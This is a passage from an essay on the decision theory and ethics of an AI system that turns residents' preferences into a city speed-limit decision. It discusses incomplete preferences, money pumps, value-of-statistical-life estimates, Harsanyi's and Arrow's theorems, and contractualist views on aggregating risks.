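Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, built a utility model that accounts separately for the number of deaths, the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk, and the fairness of how the deaths are distributed. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that both kinds of fairness affected their subjects' judgements of policies that put lives at risk.

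On premise 2, I think a preference for fairness isn't evidence of incoherence, though it makes the system's task harder. The system would need information about how the council reached a decision and how the risks were distributed, as well as how many people died.

### When a person has no preference

A resident may also have no ranking of the options. The *small-improvement argument* is the standard way to tell this apart from indifference. Suppose she can't rank either the lower limits or the present ones above the other. Then suppose the lower limits took one minute less of each resident's time. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now prefer the lower limits. She will probably still be unable to say which is better, which would mean that she wasn't indifferent and her preferences are incomplete.

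One objection is that she has an exact preference but doesn't know what it is, as someone might not know which of two jars holds more coins. That is hard to rule out, but a jar holds a definite number of coins whether or not anyone counts them, and it is not clear what would make her preference definite for a trade between deaths and minutes that she has never considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than consulting a ready-made list. They suggest representing gaps in preferences directly, for instance by giving an option a range of utilities instead of the usual single number. The system could then rank one speed limit above another only when every number in the resident's range supported the ranking.

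Some people refuse to compare lives with money. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for spending the money on other needs. They also thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. Tetlock calls trading a life for money a taboo trade-off, because people think it is wrong even to consider it.

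There are several ways to read such a refusal. If someone ranks any reduction in deaths above any amount of money or time, their preferences violate continuity. If they have no ranking of lives against money, their preferences are incomplete. Or they may have an ordinary trade-off rate that they act on whenever they drive, but strongly object to stating it. I find this last reading the most plausible for many drivers, but it won't fit everyone, and the system can't determine from a flat refusal which reading is correct.

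### Does incoherence cost anything?

Defenders of coherence often answer that people would do better to have coherent preferences, whether or not they actually do, because incoherent preferences leave them open to exploitation. The circular preferences among cars, described earlier, are the clearest case. The argument against gaps in preferences needs more steps. Call the lower limits *A*, the present limits *B*, and a version of the lower limits with badly timed traffic lights *A−*. *A−* has the same 45 deaths as *A*, but each resident loses eleven hours instead of ten. A resident prefers *A* to *A−*, but has no preference between *A* and *B*, or between *A−* and *B*.

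1. When a person has no preference between two options, they may swap one for the other.
2. What a person may choose depends only on the options still open, whatever they have given up before.
3. So the resident, starting with *A*, may swap it for *B* and then swap *B* for *A−*.
4. This leaves her with something worse than *A*, which she could have kept.
5. Rational preferences never permit such a loss.
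6. Therefore rational preferences have no gaps.

In the city, this would waste a million hours a year and save nobody.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay for people who work on AI safety. He points out that the theorems they tend to cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume conditions such as completeness. None of them proves that an agent who violates those conditions must accept a sure loss. A money pump might show this, but only with further premises, and Thornley rejects premise 2. An agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The resident can still give up *A* for *B*, but she then refuses *A−*, so her preferences stay incomplete and she loses nothing.

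Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of these arguments, accepts premise 2. He would say that once *A* is gone, it is irrelevant to how *B* compares with *A−*. On this view, two residents with the same preferences and the same remaining options should be free to make the same choice, even if only one of them used to have *A*. This is somewhat persuasive as a claim about ideal rationality, but much less so as a warning about exploitation, because a council that keeps minutes can easily follow Thornley's rule.

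John Wentworth and David Lorell instead reply that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit in advance to ways of filling them, and will end up acting much like agents with complete preferences. Sami Petersen has answered with a formal rule for choosing under incomplete preferences, which he argues avoids sure losses without filling the gaps. The dispute is partly about how much an agent can plan ahead, and it remains unsettled.

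Thornley's rule would also stop someone with circular preferences from trading round the circle forever, but it would do so by making them refuse a trade they want. The resident with a gap in her preferences gives up nothing she prefers when she refuses *A−*, because she doesn't prefer it to *B*. So the case for transitivity seems to me considerably stronger than the case for completeness, and premise 2 does not strictly require completeness.

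### Correcting preferences before using them

If residents' answers conflict, the system could correct the mistakes first and act on the corrected preferences. The strongest case for this comes from another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about money. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

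Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. Yet the popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, which is worse than the unpopular pair's 25% chance of winning $250 and 75% chance of losing $750. When a new group of 86 people saw the pairs added up, all of them chose the unpopular pair. Here a system could justifiably correct people's choices, because they all agree on the answer once they see the sums.

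Adding up the deaths doesn't settle the disease problem, because both programmes lose 400 people on average and a coherent person may prefer either. A resident who sees both wordings side by side learns that her answers conflict, but not which one to give up. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct such answers. An analyst estimates how far loss aversion and the misweighting of probabilities have distorted someone's answers, removes the distortion, and treats what is left as the person's true utilities.

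Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors hide. They found no evidence in psychology for such an agent. They imagine someone in a cafeteria who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, he may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front, without being mistaken about the cake, the fruit or his health. Removing his errors therefore need not leave a preference that is independent of the display. Kühberger similarly takes framing effects in general to reflect adaptive ways of thinking rather than simple irrationality.

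Someone who defends correcting preferences can drop the idea of an inner agent and correct only what people themselves would accept as a mistake. This works well for the $240 gamble and probably for insensitivity to small risks, where someone who had looked at the dots might be glad to revise her earlier answer. It works less well for the disease problem, because a person might settle on either programme after reflection, and her choice might depend on which wording she read last.

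Correcting a resident's answers matters to the city only when some are above and others below the ten hours lost to the lower limits. If her answers range from six to fifteen hours and she keeps them after seeing the figures, any single corrected number will be partly the system's choice.

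## How much people will give up to avoid a death

Premise 2 also requires each resident to have a usable trade-off rate between deaths and other things. Economists have estimated such rates since the 1960s, usually in money, and call the result the value of a statistical life (VSL).

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay at most $100 to remove it. Together they would pay up to $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Dividing one person's $100 by the 1 in 100,000 risk gives the same figure. Each person has put a price on removing a small risk, not on a life. The VSL is a rate, so it can describe a tiny change in risk, just as "60 kilometres an hour" can describe a car that drives for one minute.

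### Deriving the rate from expected utility

Let *w* be a person's wealth and *p* her chance of dying this year. Let u(*w*) be the utility of having that wealth if she lives, and v(*w*) its utility if she dies, which need not be zero because she may care about what her family inherits. Her expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × u(*w*) + *p* × v(*w*).

Suppose she can lower *p* by a tiny amount *r* if she pays a small sum *c*. The lower risk raises her expected utility by *r* × (u(*w*) − v(*w*)). The payment lowers it by *c* × ((1 − *p*)u′(*w*) + *p*v′(*w*)), where u′(*w*) and v′(*w*) are the extra utility that one more dollar would bring if she lives and if she dies. The most she should pay is the *c* that makes the gain equal the loss. The VSL is this *c* divided by *r*:

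VSL = (u(*w*) − v(*w*)) / ((1 − *p*)u′(*w*) + *p*v′(*w*)).

The numerator is how much better it is for her to live than to die with the same wealth. The denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to her on average, given that she may not live to spend it. Her VSL is therefore high if she has a lot to live for or if an extra dollar matters little to her, and both are more likely if she is rich. It also rises with *p* if she gets more from a dollar alive than dead, because someone in great danger has less reason to save money.

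Her VSL doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of her utility scale. Doubling u and v doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and adding the same constant to u and v leaves the top and bottom unchanged. So the council can compare two residents' VSLs as sums of money, although it can't tell whether a dollar matters equally to both of them.

### Wages, purchases and surveys

Many estimates come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 a year more, the workers who take it accept $10 million per expected death. But real jobs differ in other ways too. Dangerous work is often dirty or exhausting, and if part of the extra pay compensates for that, the estimate is too high. Workers with better prospects tend to choose jobs that are both safer and better paid, which can make the estimate too low, or even zero. The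 people who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most people do, or not know how dangerous the job is.

Economists also look at what people pay for safety. Someone who buys a $50 bicycle helmet that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 seems to have a VSL of at least $5 million, and someone who doesn't buy it seems to have a lower one. But helmets are also uncomfortable, so the second person may be avoiding the discomfort rather than the price, and their VSL may be higher than it seems. Estimates from car purchases usually err in the other direction and come out too high, because a safer car is often bigger and more pleasant to drive, and the buyer is paying for that too.

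Surveys avoid these problems by describing one exact risk and asking what people would pay to reduce it. However, respondents don't actually have to pay, and people tend to promise more than they pay when the choice is real. Their answers also barely rise with the size of the reduction, so a survey that asks about a smaller reduction will produce a higher VSL.

### States that raised their speed limits

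In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph (about 90 km/h) to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways only, and forty did so immediately. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) treats these decisions as choices between saving travel time and saving lives.

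They had usable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit, which they compared with seven that kept it at 55. Safer cars or a run of bad weather could have changed the number of deaths too, so within each state they also compared rural interstates with similar roads where the limit had to stay the same.

Average speeds on the affected roads rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, but the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. In The Daily Princetonian's *professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), Ashenfelter estimated that the higher speeds saved 45 million hours and led to 360 deaths, or 125,000 hours saved per death. At the average wage in those states, $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars, those 125,000 hours are worth about $1.54 million. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so that is about $3 million today.

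The $1.54 million is an upper limit on the VSL in these states. Someone who sells a bicycle for $80 values it at no more than $80. Similarly, a state that accepts one more death in exchange for $1.54 million worth of time values avoiding that death at no more than $1.54 million. The seven states that kept the old speed limit may have valued avoiding a death more. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in an earlier working paper with the same title, also tried to estimate the VSL itself. Their estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

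Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), puts the value of the time saved per death at between $1.44 million and $1.64 million, using only the differences in travel time and deaths that came from the change in the law. An ordinary regression of travel time on deaths for the same roads finds almost no connection between them, which would make the time saved per death worth about $40,000 at most. The regression is probably misleading because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for instance in bad weather, and this hides the effect of speed on deaths.

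The paper also treats each state as a separate study. The estimates range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, although chance alone could explain the spread. Their weighted average is $1.14 million. If journals had published only the statistically significant estimates, readers would have seen results from just three states, with an average of $2.31 million, about twice the figure from the full data.

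### Whether a speed limit reveals what voters prefer

We can infer residents' preferences from a state's decision only if the legislators knew what they were trading and voted roughly as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. The National Research Council had summarised the evidence on speed and deaths in a widely circulated 1984 report. None of the states later reversed its decision. After Congress abolished the national limit in 1995, most states raised their limits further, and by the end of 1997 only three still had a 55 mph limit on rural interstates.

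It's less clear that legislators expected anything like a 35% rise in the fatality rate. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities in the United States* (Farmer, 2019) found that between 1993 and 2017, a 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit went with an 8.5% higher fatality rate on interstates and freeways. Two such increases would add about 18%, half of what Ashenfelter and Greenstone found. The years and roads differ, so both results could be right. If the legislators of 1987 had expected an 18% rise, they would have thought they were gaining about 250,000 hours per death, and the upper limit on what they thought a life was worth would be twice as high. To infer a trade-off rate from a choice, we also need to know what the chooser believed.

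The evidence that voters were content is also fairly weak. Long-distance drivers and haulage firms notice a faster road every day, while people killed because of the higher limit never find out that the old one would have saved them. A state might therefore keep its higher limit for decades, even if most voters would have rejected it after seeing the figures. And a vote that reflects the typical driver's preferences is little evidence of what residents with other preferences want, such as those who don't drive.

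### The figures governments use

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department chose $9.1 million for 2012 after reviewing the research, and has since adjusted that figure for inflation and rising real incomes. The current figure is more than four times the upper limit from the speed-limit study, even when that limit is converted to today's prices.

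Australia's government uses a value of A$5.87 million (less than US$4 million) for 2025. The difference in income between the two countries is far too small to explain the gap. Some of it may reflect different attitudes to risk, but much of it probably comes from which studies each government relies on.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew this policy on 24 February 2026 and went back to one figure for all ages.

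The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a larger change in January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines and Stationary Gas Turbines* (2026). It stopped assigning a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including avoided deaths, but it still counts what its rules cost industry. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* (2026) that the agency argued its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range of estimates, as it had before.

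The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026) reports that, under Biden, the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. The agency's spokeswoman told the newspaper that not putting a dollar value on a health effect is different from ignoring it. Mother Jones' opinion article *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the EPA has also stopped estimating how many lives its rules save and has extended the approach to vehicles, power plants and other pollutants.

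The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes one of the later cases, the repeal of stricter mercury standards for power plants, in which the EPA quantified the savings but not the health benefits. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in court in March 2026.

An agency that leaves out the value of a statistical life (VSL) still trades money against deaths. If a rule would cost $100 million and prevent 20 deaths, an agency that rejects it as too expensive has treated each death avoided as worth less than $5 million. If the agency is unsure about the estimate of 20, reporting a range, such as 5 to 40, is better than leaving the benefit blank, because a blank has the same effect on the total as a zero.

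### What an hour is worth in the city

To compare the city's lower limits with an official VSL, the system also needs a price for time. At $20 an hour, the ten million hours cost $200 million a year. Dividing this by 15 gives about $13.3 million per death avoided, slightly less than the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, so the lower limits pass. A modest change in the price of an hour reverses the result:

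| Value of an hour | Cost of the lost time | Cost per death avoided | Worth it at $14.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $150 million | $10.0 million | Yes |
| $20 | $200 million | $13.3 million | Yes |
| $25 | $250 million | $16.7 million | No |

The break-even point is $21.30 an hour. With Australia's value of a statistical life (VSL), it would be less than $6, and the lower limits would fail in every row.

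In *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, the Department of Transportation calls the value of travel time a critical factor in some of its rules, but what that value should be is very debatable. Economists commonly value time at around half the traveller's wage on personal trips and at the full cost of employing the worker on business trips. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used the full wage for everybody. At half the wage, their upper limit would have been about $0.77 million per death.

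The way the time is lost may also matter. Ten hours a year is about 100 seconds a day, and some people argue that nobody can do anything useful with 100 seconds, so the loss is worth much less than ten hours in one block. The usual reply is that small delays add up with other small delays, and that the 100 seconds will make some residents miss a train. If the council accepts the first argument and values the time at $10 an hour, the cost falls to $6.7 million per death.

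The table also counts only deaths and hours. If an hour is valued at $25, the lower limits cost $250 million and prevent deaths valued at $213 million, which is $37 million less. But slower traffic also injures fewer people, and if the council valued the avoided injuries at more than $37 million a year, the benefits would exceed the cost. A system told to "do what the residents prefer" could therefore recommend or reject the limits depending on assumptions that look like technical details, and few residents would ever learn what those assumptions were.

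Comparing the options in hours avoids having to price time. The lower limits add 667,000 hours of travel in the city per death avoided, while the American states accepted an extra death for every 125,000 hours they saved. If the states' decisions reflected what their voters wanted, and the city's residents are like those voters, the residents would readily reject the lower limits, whatever an hour is worth in dollars. But at $20 an hour, the $14.2 million figure supports the lower limits, so the two best-documented rates give opposite answers in this case.

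They would agree about many other policies. Either rate would justify a guard rail that costs $500,000 per death avoided and rule out a scheme that costs $100 million per death avoided. Existing measurements of residents' trade-off rates are good enough for decisions like these, but not for one as close as the city's.

### Rich and poor residents

The VSL rises with income. The Department of Transportation's 2013 memorandum, *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, uses an income elasticity of 1.0, so a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by 10%. If the council applied this elasticity to residents' individual incomes, it would spend four times as much to prevent a death in a neighbourhood where incomes are four times as high.

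Most people find this unacceptable, and governments usually avoid it by applying one average figure to everyone. That protects poorer residents when someone else pays for the safety, but it can work against them when they pay for it themselves. Suppose the council charges each resident $120 for a project that cuts everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000. The project costs $12 million per death avoided, so it passes if the council uses a single figure of $14.2 million. But a resident with a VSL of $8 million would pay at most $80 for that reduction, so she would rather keep her $120. Using one figure for everyone reflects a moral view about how a government should treat people, which may conflict with her preferences.

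An average VSL can also make a system misjudge which speed limits people want. Suppose this resident earns $15 an hour and values her time at that wage, while another resident earns $60 an hour and has a VSL of $32 million. Each would give up to about 533,000 hours per death avoided. The lower limits require 667,000, so both prefer the present ones. If the system gives them both the average VSL of $14.2 million but keeps their own wages, it will calculate 947,000 hours for the poorer resident and 237,000 for the richer one, and wrongly predict that the poorer resident wants the lower limits. The system could avoid this mistake by using averages for both VSL and wages, or by asking residents how many hours they would give up.

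### Small risks and certain deaths

Multiplying what people pay to avoid tiny risks doesn't reveal what anyone would accept for certain death. To see how far apart these can be, take a woman with $1 million, counting her future earnings. Suppose her utility is the tenth root of her wealth if she lives and zero if she dies. By the formula above, her VSL for small risks is ten times her wealth, or $10 million. If she faces one risk of death and no other, her preferences look like this:

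| Chance of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to run it | $10 million × the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $95,600 | $105,700 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $651,000 | $1.87 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 2 | $999,000 | $1.02 billion | $5 million |
| Certain | $1 million | No sum is enough | $10 million |

She can't pay more than she has, and she can't use compensation if she is dead. The VSL matches her choices well in the first row, roughly in the second and not at all in the last.

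Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, concluded that attempts to value life in money are "more or less doomed to failure". He considered a project that will certainly kill someone, though nobody yet knows whom. If the government knew who would die, it could not justify the project by saying that those who gain could compensate the victim, because no sum would be enough. Before the name is known, everyone faces only a small risk and would accept a modest sum to take that risk. The project then seems justified, even though it will kill the same person. Broome thought that a government's ignorance of the name was a bad reason to go ahead.

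Several economists replied to Broome, among them Jones-Lee (1979) in *Trying to value a life*. The natural reply is that nobody actually knows who will die when they decide. People choose whether to drive to work without knowing if they will be among the year's victims, and it seems reasonable for them to choose a speed limit in the same way. If every resident, knowing the risks, would rather keep the ten hours, the council needs a strong reason to overrule them all on behalf of a victim who agreed with them.

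This seems right as a defence of the residents' choice, but it doesn't answer Broome's criticism of money as a measure. In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, he says that the value of a risk is proportional to its probability, but the compensation people need for it grows faster, because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to be alive to use it. Measuring risk in money is therefore like measuring length with a rod that changes size. The change is negligible for the city's speed limits. The woman in the table would pay $149.99 to remove a risk of 15 in a million and would accept $150.01 to take it.

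Better forecasts would widen the gap between what people would pay to avoid a death and what they would demand to forgo avoiding it. Suppose an AI system could tell that the 15 people whom the lower limits would save were all among 1,000 particular residents. Each resident would then have a 1.5% chance of being one of the 15. If all 1,000 were like the woman in the table, they would pay about $9.4 million per death avoided, or demand about $10.9 million per death to keep the present limits. If the system could name all 15, those people could pay at most $1 million each, and no sum would persuade them to accept the present limits. The amounts change even though the policy and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a system that predicts crashes this well can't keep using a VSL that economists estimated from people who didn't know who would die.

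## Combining the preferences of many people

If the system learns the exact trade-off rate of each of the million residents, some rates will be high enough to favour the present limits and others low enough to favour the lower ones. The council needs one decision, so premise 3 requires an acceptable way to combine a million rankings into one.

Someone also has to decide whose preferences to include. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. The council's instruction goes beyond the council's own goals, but it leaves out commuters from neighbouring towns, who can die on the same roads.

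### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In a slightly strengthened modern form, it has three premises:

1. Each resident's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The city's own ranking of policies satisfies them too.
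3. If every resident likes one policy at least as much as another, the city ranks it at least as high. If some resident also likes it more, the city ranks it higher.

The third premise is a Pareto principle. It applies to gambles, so it concerns what residents want before anyone knows who will die. From these premises it follows that the city must rank policies by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities:

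city's utility = *w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *u*ₙ,

where every weight *w* is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with only two people. Give Ann and Ben each a scale from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best), and let the city's scale run from 0 (both at their worst) to 1 (both at their best). Now take any outcome that gives Ann utility *a* and Ben utility *b*, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

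- Heads gives Ann *a* and Ben *b*. Tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives Ann *a* and Ben 0. Tails gives Ann 0 and Ben *b*.

Ann has an even chance of *a* in both gambles, and Ben has an even chance of *b*. Neither minds which gamble the city picks, so by premise 3 the city must rank them equally. By premise 2 it ranks gambles by expected utility, so (*a*, *b*) must be worth the sum of (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*) to the city. Let *w* be the city's utility when Ann is at her best and Ben at his worst. For Ann, *a* is as good as a chance *a* of her best outcome, so (*a*, 0) is worth *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, (0, *b*) is worth *b* × *v*, where *v*, Ben's weight, is the city's utility when he is at his best and Ann at her worst. Therefore (*a*, *b*) is worth *a* × *w* + *b* × *v*.

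Critics object to the comparison of the two gambles. If *a* and *b* are equal, the first gamble always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, and the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equality could prefer the first, even though Ann and Ben have no preference. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* lists this among the objections to premise 3, along with the objection that residents may agree only because they are wrong about the facts. If everyone prefers a new junction because they mistakenly think it is safer, the city has little reason to build it. Anyone persuaded by Diamond's coin toss will reject premise 2 as well.

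### Why the weights stay open

The three premises do not determine what the weights are. Suppose that 600,000 of the city's residents drive and the other 400,000 do not. Only the drivers would lose time, and each of them would accept an extra risk of death of 30 in a million to avoid losing it. The lower limits cut everyone's risk of death by 15 in a million. On the scale from 0 (death) to 1 (surviving with no lost hours), each driver loses a net 15 millionths of a unit and each non-driver gains 15 millionths.

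With equal weights, the drivers' losses add up to 9 and the non-drivers' gains to 6, so the city keeps the present limits. If non-drivers have double weight, their gains come to 12 and the city lowers the limits. The result changes when the non-drivers' weight passes 1.5 times the drivers'. Residents' choices cannot show which weight is right, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

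Using equal weights on this scale means treating the gap between death and survival as equally large for everyone, including a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. People who count deaths and people who count life-years disagree about that judgement. Measuring everyone's gains in dollars weights people differently, and it favours richer residents because they will pay more to reduce a risk.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a principle of impartiality would determine the weights. Under this principle, two outcomes rank equally if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, so everyone's utilities must be on one scale. To apply the principle, the system must be able to tell when Ann and Ben are equally well off, which it can't learn from their preferences alone.

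Another dispute is whether the sum measures well-being at all. The economist Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe attitudes to gambles, and that a person's well-being might not rise in proportion to them. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, adding utilities gives priority to people who are worse off. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one, so Harsanyi was free to choose his own definition. She accepts the separate criticism about weights. In AI alignment, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives the same kind of sum for an AI that serves many people, and also leaves the weights unspecified.

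### Using rankings alone

A system could try to avoid the weights by ignoring how strongly residents feel and using only their rankings, as an election does. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has severe limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions on a procedure for combining rankings:

- It can handle any coherent preferences that residents might have.
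- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the city.
- No single resident's preferences always prevail.
- The city's ranking of two options depends only on how residents rank those two.

The output must also be a proper ranking, without cycles. When there are at least three options, no procedure satisfies all of these conditions.

Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it uses more than rankings. Sen later showed that using each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities avoids Arrow's result only if the procedure can also compare utilities between people. So a system that adds up utilities to avoid Arrow's result needs the weights that Harsanyi left unspecified. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, since it depends on people's preferences being incomparable.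 This is correct but incomplete, because even a capable system can make the comparison only after someone has chosen a standard for it.

Speed limits are an easier case, because residents' preferences about them usually have a simple shape. Each resident has a favourite limit and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences single-peaked, and showed in 1948 that majority voting over them never produces a cycle. Suppose the favourites are as follows:

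| Favourite limit | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20% |
| 40 km/h | 25% |
| 50 km/h | 35% |
| 60 km/h | 20% |

The median resident wants a limit of 50. That limit beats 40 or 30 because everyone whose favourite is 50 or 60 votes for it, and they make up 55% of residents. It beats 60 with 80% of the vote. If the council adopts the median favourite, residents also have no reason to lie about what they want. Someone who wants 40 can move the median only by claiming to want 60, which would move it further from 40.

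A few residents may prefer 30 but rank 60 second, because they think 40 would slow everybody down without saving anyone. The median usually still wins despite a few such exceptions. A more serious limitation is that the result would be the same even if the 45% who want 30 or 40 had far more at stake than the rest.

### Three road policies and a voting cycle

Preferences are often not single-peaked when policies move risk from one group to another. Suppose the city can divide its road space in three ways. *Wide roads* gives the main roads entirely to cars. *Cycle lanes* takes a lane from cars on each main road, so some drivers cut through side streets. *Closed streets* shuts the side streets to through traffic, so cars crowd onto the main roads and cyclists use the side streets. A third of the voters drive, a third cycle, and a third live on side streets and mostly walk. Each policy leads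 to 45 deaths a year, divided differently:

| Policy | Drivers killed | Cyclists killed | Side-street residents killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide roads | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Cycle lanes | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Closed streets | 25 | 15 | 5 |

If each group cares only about its own deaths, the rankings are:

1. Drivers: wide roads, then cycle lanes, then closed streets.
2. Cyclists: cycle lanes, then closed streets, then wide roads.
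3. Side-street residents: closed streets, then wide roads, then cycle lanes.

Drivers and side-street residents prefer wide roads to cycle lanes. Drivers and cyclists prefer cycle lanes to closed streets. Cyclists and side-street residents prefer closed streets to wide roads. Every policy therefore loses to another by two to one, although each group's preferences are transitive. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that these rankings are not single-peaked, however the options are arranged in a line. With three options in a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but here each policy comes last for some group.

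If the council holds two votes in a row, the policy it saves for the second vote always wins. Whoever sets the agenda therefore decides the outcome, and an AI system that chooses which comparisons to show residents would be setting the agenda.

Majority voting also doesn't account for the size of each group's loss. Suppose better crash barriers cut the yearly deaths under wide roads to 1 driver, 21 cyclists and 11 side-street residents, or 33 in all. The rankings stay the same, so a majority still prefers closed streets to wide roads, even though closed streets would kill 12 more people a year.

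### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek denied in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) what has seemed obvious so far, that 12 more deaths are worse. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He argued that each person's death is a terrible loss to that person, but nobody suffers all five losses, so they do not add up to a bigger loss for anyone.

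The usual reply starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss is fair because the two claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the decision procedure stays the same, that person's life has made no difference to what happens. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon used an argument of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) to justify saving the larger group without adding up benefits. The argument is fairly convincing when everyone stands to lose the same thing, but it doesn't settle what to do when people on one side would lose their lives and people on the other would lose only hours of their time.

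Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has another hour to run. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. He compares complaints one person at a time, and no viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes is nearly as strong as Jones's.

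This seems to forbid almost all driving when applied to road deaths. A person who dies under the current speed limits loses the rest of their life, while a driver under lower limits loses less than a day a year to slower travel. The same comparison would then favour cutting the limits again, until cars hardly moved.

Alastair Norcross turned this around in *Comparing Harms* (1997), using speed limits to argue that enough small benefits can outweigh a death. His argument runs roughly as follows:

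1. A lower national speed limit would save lives every year.
2. Its main cost would be a small inconvenience to each of a very large number of people.
3. A society does nothing wrong by keeping the higher limit.
4. So it can be permissible to let some people die in order to spare many others a small inconvenience.
5. If small inconveniences can add up in this way, so can other small harms, such as headaches.

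Premise 3 can be questioned, since some people think present speed limits are wrong. But rejecting it in general would mean accepting a very slow society. Most critics instead deny that step 4 follows. Viewers of the match gain at Jones's expense, whereas on the roads, as in the economists' reply to Broome, each person accepts a small risk in advance for their own benefit, so nobody loses out for the sake of others when the decision is made.

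Johann Frick developed this defence in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He asks whether a policy can be justified to each person given their prospects when the decision is made. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed limb. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, even though about a thousand children would die.

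This is a good answer to Norcross when risks and benefits go to the same people, but in the city they often go to different people. A child who walks to school runs a higher risk so that drivers can save time, and gets little in return. The council would need to compare utilities between people to decide whether the child's complaint about a risk of 15 in a million is stronger than a driver's complaint about lost hours. So Frick's method doesn't avoid Harsanyi's problem with weights.

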